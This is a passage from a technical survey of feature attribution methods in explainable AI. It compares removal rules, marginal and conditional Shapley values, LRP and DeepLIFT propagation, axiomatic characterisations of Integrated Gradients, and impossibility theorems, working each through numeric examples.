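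*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reprints the table with the single random number for Integrated Gradients and the masks containing a single 1 for occlusion. It also extends the comparison from input features to training examples and internal parts of a model. For instance, a datamodel is a linear fit like LIME's in which each zero or one records whether a training example was included. Its weights estimate how much each example contributed to a prediction, but every mask requires training a new model.

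## Classifications by removal rule and by propagation rule

The proofs so far mostly replace absent features with a fixed baseline and ignore the model's internal structure. Two classifications address these limitations, one grouping perturbation methods by how they remove features and the other grouping gradient methods by how they pass scores back through a network's layers.

### Three choices in removing features

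Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe 26 methods by three choices: what replaces the removed features, which behaviour of the model to explain, and how to summarise the effects of removing different sets. These are some of their entries:

| Method | Replacement for removed features | Behaviour explained | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | remove one feature |
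| PredDiff | draws conditional on other features | prediction | remove one feature |
| LIME for images | default value, such as grey | prediction | linear fit |
| LIME for tables | draws that avoid the original value | prediction | linear fit |
| KernelSHAP | draws that ignore the kept features | prediction | Shapley value |
| SHAP as first defined | draws conditional on the kept features | prediction | Shapley value |
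| SAGE | draws conditional on the kept features | loss over a data set | Shapley value |

Any combination of the three choices gives a method, and Covert and colleagues tried more than 60 new ones. Integrated Gradients is not among the 26 methods, because it changes features gradually instead of removing sets of them.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* had earlier grouped methods by the form of their results. It called a method additive if its explanation is φ₀ + Σ φᵢ·zᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and used this form to relate LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation to SHAP. But any list of d scores fits the additive form, however it was calculated. The three choices are more informative because they specify how the scores are calculated.

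The choice of which model behaviour to explain can reverse the sign of a feature's score. Suppose a model predicts 10 where the truth is 6, and would predict 8 without a certain feature. The feature's occlusion score for the prediction is 2. If the sign is set so that helpful features score above zero, its score for the squared error is −12, because including the feature raises the error from 4 to 16.

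For the summary, LIME's regression without a penalty can return occlusion scores or Shapley values, depending on how it weights the masks. Covert and colleagues add that it returns the effect of each feature alone if it gives weight only to the empty mask and the masks with one feature.

Covert and colleagues also require that the output for a set of kept features not depend on the values of the removed ones. Two of the removal rules they list fail this requirement. Blurring part of a photograph leaves large shapes, such as mountains, visible. LIME for tables replaces a discrete feature with a value other than its own, so a yes/no feature always flips, and the replacement still depends on the original value.

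### Marginal and conditional replacement

The removal rule matters even for a model that depends on only one of its inputs. One example is explaining the output of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ at (1, 1), where both features are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.8.

Marginal replacement, which many papers call interventional, draws the absent features from the data without regard to the kept ones. Conditional replacement, which many papers call observational, draws them from their distribution given the kept ones. In this example, the two rules differ only when x₂ is present and x₁ is absent. The marginal rule then uses the overall average of x₁, which is 0. The conditional rule uses the average of x₁ among cases with x₂ = 1, which for normal features is the correlation times the value of x₂, or 0.8.

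| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Under the marginal rule, x₁ adds 1 in either order, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, which averages 0.6. The other 0.4 goes to x₂, which the model never uses. With a correlation of ρ, the conditional scores are (1 − ρ/2, ρ/2), so x₂ would get half the credit if it were an exact copy of x₁.

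The same change of rule affects occlusion differently. Its marginal scores are also (1, 0), but its conditional scores are (0.2, 0), since most of x₁'s contribution can be inferred from x₂. Covert and colleagues warn that removing one feature at a time can give near-zero scores to every feature in a correlated group, even when the group matters.

### The case for each rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal rule on causal grounds. A program's inputs cause its output, so the effect of an input is what happens to the output when someone sets that input to a value and leaves the others alone. Observing x₂ = 1 in the data also changes what one expects of x₁, but setting the second input to 1 does not. How the features influence each other in the world does not matter here, because the program is the only causal system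 being studied.

Janzing and colleagues' central example is a duplicate feature that the model doesn't use but that gets credit under the conditional rule. They explain that this is consistent with the Shapley value's guarantee that a player who never adds anything gets zero, because the guarantee concerns the value function v, not the model f. In the table above, adding x₂ raises conditional v from 0 to 0.8, though x₂ adds nothing to f. The original definition of SHAP used the conditional rule and treated the marginal rule as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the definition should have used the marginal rule.

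Another difficulty is that conditional scores depend on which features the analyst includes in the explanation. If the explanation above left out x₂, the score of x₁ would rise from 0.6 to 1 with no change to the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect for a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When body mass index was added to the explanation, it received credit although the model did not use it, and the scores of the other features fell.

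The objection to the marginal rule is that it runs the model on inputs unlike any in the data. Keeping x₁ = 1 and drawing x₂ independently gives x₂ ≤ −2 about once in 44 draws. Among real cases with x₁ = 1, a value of −2 lies more than four and a half standard deviations from the mean, and training does not determine what a model does on such inputs. Suppose the model is x₁ plus a fault that adds 100 whenever x₁ − x₂ exceeds 3, which happens for about one real input in a million. The marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) change from (1, 0) to about (2.14, −1.14), while the conditional values stay at (0.6, 0.4) to two decimals. The marginal scores do describe the model, including its fault, but almost no real input triggers that fault. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland made this argument for risk management, where strongly correlated features can receive implausibly large scores.

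Covert and colleagues support the conditional rule with a uniqueness result. If f(x) estimates the probability of a label given all the features, then predictions from subsets of the features should also be probabilities, and they should be consistent with one another under the laws of probability. Given the distribution of the data, the only prediction that meets these requirements is the average of f over the conditional distribution of the missing features. A fixed baseline meets them only for an imaginary distribution in which every feature always has its baseline value. The argument depends on the user wanting to know what the features reveal about the label. Covert and colleagues concede that a user who wants to know how the model calculates its output may prefer another rule.

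Chen and colleagues tried to match each rule to a use. For loans, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub, then set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when they ranked the features by marginal score. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from the average, which is exactly the contribution removed by setting the feature to its average.

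Chen and colleagues' other experiment used gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response as the sum of the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than marginal scores did, because conditioning gives some credit to the dropped genes. But they also found that marginal scores reflected the correlations when the model was an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. This weakens the case for using conditional scores to discover relevant genes, since changing the model can also spread the credit.

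Conditional replacement is also hard to carry out because it needs the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones, for every set of kept features. Continuous data usually contain no cases that match the kept values exactly, so practitioners assume normal distributions, train a generative model, or train a second network to imitate the original one when some features are hidden. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers both this extra modelling and the marginal rule's unrealistic inputs to be serious problems.

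*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another rule, which gives the absent features the values they would take if somebody set the kept ones in the real world. This requires a causal diagram of the features. If x₂ causes x₁ and nothing else links them, setting x₂ to 1 moves x₁ to 0.8 on average, and the scores are (0.6, 0.4). If x₁ causes x₂, or a third factor causes both, setting x₂ does not change x₁, and the scores are (1, 0). The same data and model thus give different scores under different causal assumptions.

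I don't expect a theorem to settle this dispute, because the rules answer different questions. The case for the marginal rule is stronger when the goal is to find out what a program does with its inputs, because a score of 0.4 for an unused feature is a poor guide to debugging. This holds only if the user checks how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs.

### A modified chain rule for LRP and DeepLIFT

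For gradient-based methods, the corresponding choice is how to propagate a score back through the network. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z = Σ wᵢ·xᵢ + b, and then outputs a(z), where a is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths between them, and each path contributes the product of the weights and slopes a′(z) along it.

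Ancona and colleagues show that two methods which look quite different from gradients keep this rule and change only the slopes.

| Method | Used in place of the slope | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | a′(z), the slope itself | xᵢ |
| ε-LRP | a(z)/z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (a(z) − a(z₀))/(z − z₀) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

Here z₀ is the unit's weighted sum when the network receives the baseline.

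Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions wᵢ·xᵢ to its sum z. The ε in ε-LRP is a small number that prevents division by zero. To see where the ratio comes from, write a unit's relevance as m·a(z), where m is 1 at the output. Its input i receives

m·a(z) · wᵢ·xᵢ/z = m · [a(z)/z] · wᵢ · xᵢ.

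This is again a multiplier times xᵢ, and the multiplier has gained one weight and one ratio a(z)/z. Repeating this step until we reach the inputs gives the chain rule with that ratio in place of each slope.

For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so ε-LRP is the same as Gradient × Input on a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no bias terms and a(0) = 0, as with ReLU or tanh, because every z₀ is then zero. On ReLU networks without biases, all three methods give the same attributions as Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline.

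The sigmoid function does not meet the condition because it equals 1/2 at zero. At z = 0.01, its slope is about 0.25, but the ratio a(z)/z is about 50. A unit with z near zero can therefore dominate the explanation. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful scores on sigmoid networks.

DeepLIFT compares every unit's activity with its activity at the baseline, and its ratio is the average slope of the nonlinearity between the two. For a single unit, this gives the same scores as Integrated Gradients. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with baseline (−1, 0) and input (0, 3), the ratio is 3/4 and the scores are 0.75 and 2.25. DeepLIFT also handles 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where Gradient × Input gives a score of 0. With a baseline of 0, the ratio is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the feature gets the full score of 1.

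With more layers the match is only approximate, because DeepLIFT multiplies the average gradients of successive nonlinearities, while Integrated Gradients averages the product of their gradients. Take ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Both ReLUs have a ratio of 1/2, so DeepLIFT gives x₁ a score of 2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2 and x₂ a score of 1 · 1/2 = 1/2. On the straight path, the output stays flat for the first two thirds, after which both gradients are 1, so Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass, while Integrated Gradients needs many, and the two usually agree closely on trained networks that don't multiply activations together.

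### Where multiplication breaks the rule

Ancona and colleagues show that their form of DeepLIFT loses completeness on the function ReLU(x₁ − 1)·ReLU(x₂). At (2, 1) with a zero baseline, both factors equal 1, so the scores should sum to 1. The first ReLU has a ratio of 1/2 and the second a ratio of 1. The modified chain rule keeps the ordinary derivative of a product, so the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor. The scores are therefore 2 · 1/2 · 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 for x₂, which sum to 2.

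The same doubling occurs wherever the output is positive, because each feature gets the whole product, as in occlusion. The product x₁·x₂ alone produces the same doubling, so the ReLUs are not the cause. Integrated Gradients gives 3/4 and 1/4 because it lowers both factors together and so counts the product once.

Modern networks often multiply values that both depend on the input. Recurrent networks do this with gates, and transformers multiply the content of each token by attention weights. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains that attention and layer normalisation break LRP's conservation of relevance. One remedy holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics at their observed values and passes relevance only through the content. In the product above, holding the first factor at 1 gives scores of (0, 1). These scores sum to the output, but x₁ gets 0 even though the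 output would be 0 without it. Such scores take the attention pattern as given, so they do not explain why the network attended where it did.

The modified chain rule also does not cover a popular version of LRP, the αβ-rule, which *Playing the Network Backward* describes as a game between two players. The αβ-rule separates positive from negative contributions, divides each by its own total, and weights the resulting shares of relevance by α and −β, with α − β = 1. Suppose a ReLU unit receives contributions of 3 and −1, giving it an output and relevance of 2. The ε-rule passes back 3 and −1. The αβ-rule passes back 2 and 0 with α = 1 and β = 0, or 4 and −2 with α = 2 and β = 1. Because the αβ-rule scales the two contributions by different factors, no single replacement for the unit's slope can reproduce it.

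### Rules that depend on the wiring

Replacing slopes by ratios has another cost. A method is implementation invariant if it gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. Ordinary gradients have this property, since a derivative does not depend on how somebody wrote the function down. Sundararajan and colleagues use two small networks to show that DeepLIFT lacks it:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
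- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks give equal outputs for every input. At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. ε-LRP also gives the same scores for both, (3, −1), because it is equivalent to Gradient × Input on ReLU networks. Those scores sum to 2 rather than the output of 1 because the bias accounts for the remaining −1.

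Whether invariance is desirable depends on what one wants to explain. Janzing and colleagues remark in a footnote that the axiom is pointless when applied to functions, because two networks that compute the same function are then the same object. It is meaningful only when applied to algorithms. A reader who wants to know how a particular network reaches its answer may accept scores that depend on its implementation, but should not treat them as facts about its input-output behaviour.

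### Linearity as the boundary

Most methods that the unifications cover are linear in the model. A quick test is to explain −f instead of f, which should reverse the sign of every attribution.

A linear attribution method gives −f the negative of the map it gives f. Saliency in absolute values is not linear, because gradients of 4 and −4 both become 4. Guided backpropagation is not linear either, because it discards negative gradients at each ReLU on the backward pass. For f(x) = ReLU(x) at x = 1, it returns 1, but for −f it returns 0 instead of −1. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a convolutional layer by its average gradient, sums the weighted channels at each image position, and applies a ReLU to the sum. This ReLU sets regions that count against a class to zero, so the map for −f is not the negative of the map for f. Without this ReLU, Grad-CAM would be linear for a fixed network.

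LIME is linear in the model f when its masks, weights and features are fixed, but choosing the features with the Lasso makes them depend on f. Shapley values of a loss are linear in the loss but usually not in the model. DeepLIFT cannot be linear in f because its scores are not a function of f alone.

A classical theorem explains why linear methods share a form. The Riesz representation theorem concerns Hilbert spaces, which are spaces of functions with an inner product. It states that every continuous linear map from such a space to the numbers is an inner product with one fixed element, in other words a weighted sum or integral. Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, applies it to attribution. If the score of feature i is a continuous linear function of some contributions Δᵢ(q), then

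scoreᵢ = ∫ w(q)·Δᵢ(q) dμ(q)

for exactly one weight function w. For the Shapley value, q runs over sets of features and Δᵢ is what feature i adds to each. For Integrated Gradients, q runs over points on the path, Δᵢ is the gradient there, and the weight is the constant xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

This is correct, but it is a very weak requirement on a method. For example, a rule that gives x₁ the score 7·f(0, 0) − 3·f(2, 1) and always gives x₂ zero is linear and continuous and has the required form, with weights 7 and −3, but it explains nothing. In the running example, x₂ + x₁²·x₂ at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), it returns (−15, 0).

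The weights are also unique only once the contributions and the measure μ have been chosen, so the result depends heavily on that choice. Gradient × Input, for example, uses the gradient at the end of the path. An ordinary weight function on the whole path cannot pick out a single point, but the method fits the theorem if the path shrinks to that point. Fanale acknowledges that the choice differs between methods and even between features, and that the theorem does not guarantee positive weights or complete scores.

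GRALIS, Fanale's method built on this form, illustrates the last point. It averages over sets S as the Shapley value does, but for each set it moves feature i and the members of S together from the baseline. It can also weight the sets by their closeness to the baseline. With equal closeness weights, the attributions in the running example are (4/3, 5/3), which sum to 3 instead of 5 because they include only half of the joint effect of 4. Fanale derives a formula for this shortfall.

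Some of the preprint's claims about earlier unifications do not match the original papers. It credits Ancona and colleagues with writing Grad-CAM as a gradient times an input, but they mention Grad-CAM only to exclude it as specific to convolutional networks. It lists Integrated Gradients among the methods that Covert and colleagues unify, but their table does not include it. It also attributes Grad-CAM's absence from the removal framework to the method's ReLU, but Grad-CAM is absent because it does not remove any features. Nonlinearity cannot be the reason, since the framework includes methods that select features or explain a loss.

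Further axioms make the common form more informative. Fanale cites a 2022 theorem by Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, similar to Friedman's theorem for cost sharing. It covers methods that are linear and complete, give unused features a score of zero, and never give a negative score to a feature that increases when the function is non-decreasing. The weights of such a method must form a probability distribution over paths on which no feature reverses direction. This excludes the rule with weights 7 and −3, and the remaining weights can be compared.

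## Proofs of what no attribution method can do

Each axiom added to the common form excludes some weights, and in several theorems the axioms together exclude all but one method. Such a uniqueness theorem is also an impossibility result, because every other method violates at least one of its axioms.

### The axioms behind the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients

The Shapley axioms concern a value function v:

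- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all features) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features get equal scores if adding either one to any set without them changes v by the same amount.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: the scores for v + w are the scores for v plus the scores for w.

Harsanyi dividends give a short proof of uniqueness. The function v is a sum of pieces, one for each set S, where the piece for S equals H(S) if every member of S is present and zero otherwise. In that piece, the features outside S are dummies and score zero. The members of S are interchangeable, so they score equally, and by efficiency each scores H(S)/|S|. By additivity, each feature's total score is the sum of its scores on the pieces. The running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + x₁²·x₂ at (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0), has a piece of 1 for {2} and a piece of 4 for {1, 2}, so the scores can only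 be (2, 3).

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for Integrated Gradients by first claiming that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that also preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives equal scores to any two features that have the same value and the same baseline and can be swapped without ever changing the model's output.

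*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the first claim is false. The claim relies on Friedman's theorem about cost sharing, which applies only when costs never fall as demand rises and shares are never negative. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this allows paths that double back.

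In the running example, suppose such a path goes once around the rectangle, from (0, 0) through (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (2, 0) to (2, 1). The feature x₁ gets 0 when it moves while x₂ is 0, and −4 when it moves from 2 back to 0 while x₂ is 1. The feature x₂ gets 5 − 1 + 5 = 9. The scores (−4, 9) sum to 5, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But f never decreases on this rectangle when either feature increases, so no average of paths without reversals could give x₁ a negative score.

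Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative scores if the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. To extend Friedman's theorem to models that can decrease, they add a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, apply the theorem to the sum, and use linearity to subtract what they added. This proves the theorem that Fanale cites, which is that only averages of paths without reversals satisfy the enlarged set of axioms. They leave open whether the original four axioms allow anything other than averages of paths, with or without reversals.

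They also prove a lemma that links gradient and perturbation methods. If a method satisfies linearity and dummy, the score of feature i depends on the model only through ∂f/∂xᵢ, at least for models with a gradient everywhere. If two models have the same derivative in xᵢ, their difference does not vary with xᵢ. By dummy, the score of xᵢ for that difference is zero, so by linearity xᵢ gets the same score in both models. Occlusion and Baseline Shapley satisfy both axioms, so on such models their scores are functions of the gradient, even though they are computed without it.

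The second claim is also false. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that other single paths satisfy all the axioms and are easy to construct. Serial cost sharing, for example, treats equal features alike, but its path through (1, 1) gives (11/3, 4/3) in the running example.

Serial cost sharing gives scores that depend on the units of the features. If x₁ is recorded in units twice as large, the input becomes (1, 1), the serial path becomes the diagonal, and the scores change to (8/3, 7/3). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, therefore add affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature is shifted or rescaled and the model is adjusted to match. Among methods that follow a single path without reversals, only Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom and preserves symmetry, because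 rescaling can make every feature that changes run from 0 to 1, and a path that treats equal features alike must then move them all together.

Restricting attribution to a single path excludes the Shapley value by assumption, because the Shapley value averages over d! paths. The argument for the restriction is that one path takes less computation, which is irrelevant to whether the scores are fair.

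Two of the later characterisations avoid the restriction, and both assume linearity and completeness. One adds affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Proportionality requires scores to be proportional to the features' values when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. The other adds dummy and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is everywhere at least as large as another's, its score per unit of distance from the baseline is also at least as large.

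Both sets rule out the Shapley value on the same kind of model. For example, (x₁ + x₂)³ has equal slopes in x₁ and x₂ everywhere. At (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 36 per unit, while the Shapley value gives 34 per unit for x₁ and 46 for x₂.

Proportionality is attractive if the features are two sums of money, but much less so if they are an age and an income, whose sum is meaningless. An advantage of the Shapley value is that it stays the same under every order-preserving re-encoding of the features. No method can combine this invariance with proportionality, linearity, completeness and non-decreasing positivity, because only Integrated Gradients satisfies those four axioms, and it changes under re-encoding.

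### Why two "unique" methods can coexist

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can both be unique because their axioms apply to different objects. The Shapley axioms apply to a set function, which for two features consists of four numbers (0, 0, 1 and 5 in the running example). The axioms for Integrated Gradients apply to a differentiable function on the whole rectangle between baseline and input.

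Many models share the same four numbers. One is the running example's multilinear extension, x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ in the original units. The two models are identical as set functions, so their Shapley values are the same. They still differ as differentiable functions, and their Integrated Gradients scores differ too.

The two sets of axioms differ in what symmetry requires. In the set function, the 4 units of joint effect appear only when both features are present, so the features are interchangeable and must share the 4 units equally. Swapping x₁ and x₂ in the differentiable function turns x₁²·x₂ into x₂²·x₁, so the features are not interchangeable and symmetry preservation imposes no constraint.

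A uniqueness theorem therefore cannot establish which of the two methods to use. A user first has to decide whether the model's behaviour between the corners should count, because the axioms already assume an answer.

### Sensitivity-n

Some requirements are too strong for any method. Ancona and colleagues define one called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, the scores of those features add up to the drop in output when all n go to the baseline together:

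Σ over i in S of scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the features in S at baseline), for every S with n members.

Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's score to equal its occlusion score. Sensitivity-d, where d is the number of features, is the same as completeness. In the running example, Sensitivity-1 requires the scores to be 4 and 5, and Sensitivity-2 requires them to sum to 5, so no pair of scores meets both conditions.

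This is typical because there are more equations than scores. With 10 features, there are 1,023 non-empty sets, each with its own equation, and only 10 scores to satisfy them all.

Ancona and colleagues state in Proposition 4 that Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task at hand. Linearity is sufficient because, in a linear model with a zero baseline, each method gives feature i its coefficient times its value, and removing several features reduces the output by exactly the sum of their attributions. For the converse, they argue that a nonlinear model must contain two features whose joint removal changes the output by an amount different from the sum of their separate effects. Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2 then conflict, as they do in the running example.

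The converse needs two corrections. The first is that a conflicting pair of features need not exist. For example, if the function is the logical OR of three features, all equal to 1, with a zero baseline, removing any one or two of them leaves the output at 1. Scores of zero for every feature therefore satisfy Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2. The conflict appears only when all three features are removed, because the output drops by 1 but the scores sum to zero.

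The proposition's use of "linear" also needs correcting. The model x₁² + x₂ is not linear, but at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, the scores 4 and 1 match the drop in output for every set of features. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all return these scores. Gradient × Input returns 8 and 1, so the proposition still holds as a statement about all of Ancona and colleagues' methods together. For a single method, scores that satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n exist if and only if the joint effect H(S) is zero for every set of two or more features, which is a weaker condition than linearity.

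Few neural networks meet that condition, so one number per feature usually cannot predict the effect of removing every group of features. How closely a method's scores predict these effects has to be measured.

### The no free lunch theorem

Han and colleagues, who treat explanations as simple models fitted to f in some neighbourhood, proved that no explanation fits well in every neighbourhood. Let G be the class of simple models, such as linear ones, and define the distance from f to G as the worst error of the best simple model:

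d(f, G) = min over g in G of (max over all inputs of the loss between f and g).

Suppose an explanation g* fits f in one neighbourhood with a loss of at most ε. The theorem guarantees another neighbourhood in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

The proof extends the second neighbourhood along a straight line from x to the input where g* has its largest loss. Since g* belongs to G, that loss is at least d(f, G), which is defined as the smallest worst-case loss of any member of G.

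This argument does not use the first neighbourhood or the number ε, so the same conclusion holds for a linear model chosen at random. It also places no limit on how far away the second neighbourhood may reach. Consider f(x) = x² for x between 0 and 2, with absolute error as the loss. The best line, 2x − 1/2, is never off by more than 1/2, so d(f, G) = 1/2. The tangent at the input x = 2 is 4x − 4, which is off by 4 at x = 0, as expected from the theorem. But within 0.1 of the input, the tangent is never off by more than 0.01, so the larger error elsewhere does not affect a user who asks only about that region.

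So the theorem is true but adds little to the observation that a straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere. If f itself belongs to G, the distance is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, as Han and colleagues note. They conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood. I agree, but a better reason is that different neighbourhoods have different best fits. In the running example, a linear fit to masks gives (2, 3) under the Shapley kernel and nearly (4, 5) under a narrow LIME kernel.

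### What complete and linear scores reveal about a model

A more damaging result concerns the model's behavior near the input, where an explanation should work best. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that a user who tries to infer this behavior from the attributions of a complete and linear method may do no better than guess at random. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The baseline may also be a distribution, in which case the scores must add up to f(x) minus the average output over that distribution.

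In algorithmic recourse, someone who has received an unfavourable decision wants to know whether raising a feature, such as income, would improve the outcome. In spurious feature detection, an engineer wants to know whether the output changes at all when a feature varies near its value in the input. Bilodeau and colleagues treat each of these user tasks as a hypothesis test that takes the attributions as input and returns an answer.

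Three functions of one feature show the difficulty. Each outputs 0 at the baseline z = 0 and 2 at the input z = 2, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 2 for all three.

| Function | Score at z = 2 | Slope near z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| z | 2 | 1 |
| 2z up to z = 1, then constant at 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3z up to z = 1, then 4 − z | 2 | −1 |

Raising the feature helps for the first function, has no effect for the second and hurts for the third. Suppose a test outputs "raising it helps" with probability p when the score is 2. The test is then right about the first function with probability p and about the third with probability 1 − p. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would if someone ignored the score and tossed a biased coin. No test based on the score can raise the sum, because the score is the same for both functions.

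Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If a model is a sum of single-feature functions, a complete and linear method scores each feature from its own function, so the same substitution works for any feature without changing the other scores.

The theorem requires a model class rich enough to contain functions like those in the table, and ReLU networks can represent all three. It also requires a baseline that lets the function change outside the region the user asks about. If the user asked whether the output at z = 2 exceeds the output at z = 0, the score would give the exact answer.

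This result is stronger than the no free lunch theorem because the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user cares about rather than one chosen afterwards. But it is a worst-case result. It shows that the output can fall even when the score is positive, without estimating how often this happens in trained models.

The theorem covers only attribution methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately summarise it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

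The argument does not apply to methods that are not complete. The signed gradient is 1, 0 and −1 for the three functions, which is enough to answer the recourse question for small enough changes. Absolute-value saliency is 1, 0 and 1, so it is the same for the first and third functions. For larger changes, even the signed gradient is not enough, because a function can change direction just beyond the input.

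Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their task concretely and then query the model directly. For example, at z = 1.9 and z = 2.1, the first function in the table returns 1.9 and 2.1, the second returns 2 at both points, and the third returns 2.1 and 1.9. Direct queries also need an assumption, because a function could do anything between two tested points. If the magnitude of its slope never exceeds L, tests spaced h apart can miss a change of at most L·h/2. The number of runs grows quickly when many features are varied jointly.

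### When explanations rule something out

The example suggests that knowing more about the model can also help. If a user knows that the output never falls as the feature rises, they can use the score of 2 to rule out the third function, but they still cannot tell the first from the second.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* develops this idea into a general theory for tabular data. A user starts with a class of functions that may include the model. The prediction at x narrows the class to functions with that output at x, and the explanation narrows it further to functions that would receive the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of inputs, the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of outputs on the sample than before.

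By this definition, gradients are uninformative on the class of all differentiable functions, and SHAP scores with marginal replacement are uninformative on the class of all decision trees. A sufficiently deep tree can have a tiny box around each sampled input with any output there, and its outputs elsewhere can be chosen to keep the averages behind the SHAP scores the same. Both methods remain uninformative for any finite number of explanations.

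Guarantees become possible again when the model class is simpler. SHAP is informative for shallow trees, and gradients are informative for functions with small gradients and small curvature. For example, if a one-feature function has output 2 and slope 1 at x, and its slope changes by at most 1 per unit, then raising the feature by 0.5 must give an output between 2.375 and 2.625. Without a limit on curvature, the slope at x would not restrict the output at that point.

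Limited curvature also makes Integrated Gradients more stable. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that if the gradient changes at a bounded rate, small changes in the input cause only proportionally small changes in the scores. This guarantee does not extend to functions with kinks. For max(x₁, x₂) with a zero baseline, moving the input from (1, 1.01) to (1.01, 1) changes the scores from (0, 1.01) to (1.01, 0).

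*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* concludes that local explanations can be useful at every input only if the model is already simple. According to the paper, this may matter little for debugging or exploratory work but is a serious problem where people rely on an explanation for safety or legal reasons. To address this, the paper suggests publishing further facts along with the explanation, such as how robust the model is.

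The remedy is hard to apply to large networks. ReLU networks have kinks, where no bound on curvature can hold, and few developers could certify a useful bound for smooth networks. The definition of an informative explanation is also lenient. An explanation can qualify by ruling out a single pattern of outputs, so it may still leave the user's question unanswered.

Even for a linear model, a nonzero attribution score does not show that a feature is statistically associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects results by Kindermans, Wilming and others on suppressor variables, which have no such association but help a model cancel noise in another feature. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give these variables nonzero scores.

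For example, let x₁ be a signal plus noise and let x₂ be the noise alone, with signal and noise independent and standard normal. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal perfectly, although x₂ is independent of the signal. At (3, 1) the output is 2, and the Shapley values are (3, −1) with marginal replacement and (1.75, 0.25) with conditional replacement. If the signal measured a disease, a doctor would be wrong to conclude from x₂'s score under either rule that x₂ is related to the disease, but an engineer would be right to conclude that the model uses x₂.

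## Experiments that test the proofs and compare the methods

Anyone can test some of the theorems by running code, for example by checking whether two methods return the same scores or whether a method recovers the weights of a linear model. Ranking the methods by quality is harder because it requires a standard of correctness, and several popular standards favour particular methods by construction.

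### Tests of predicted equality

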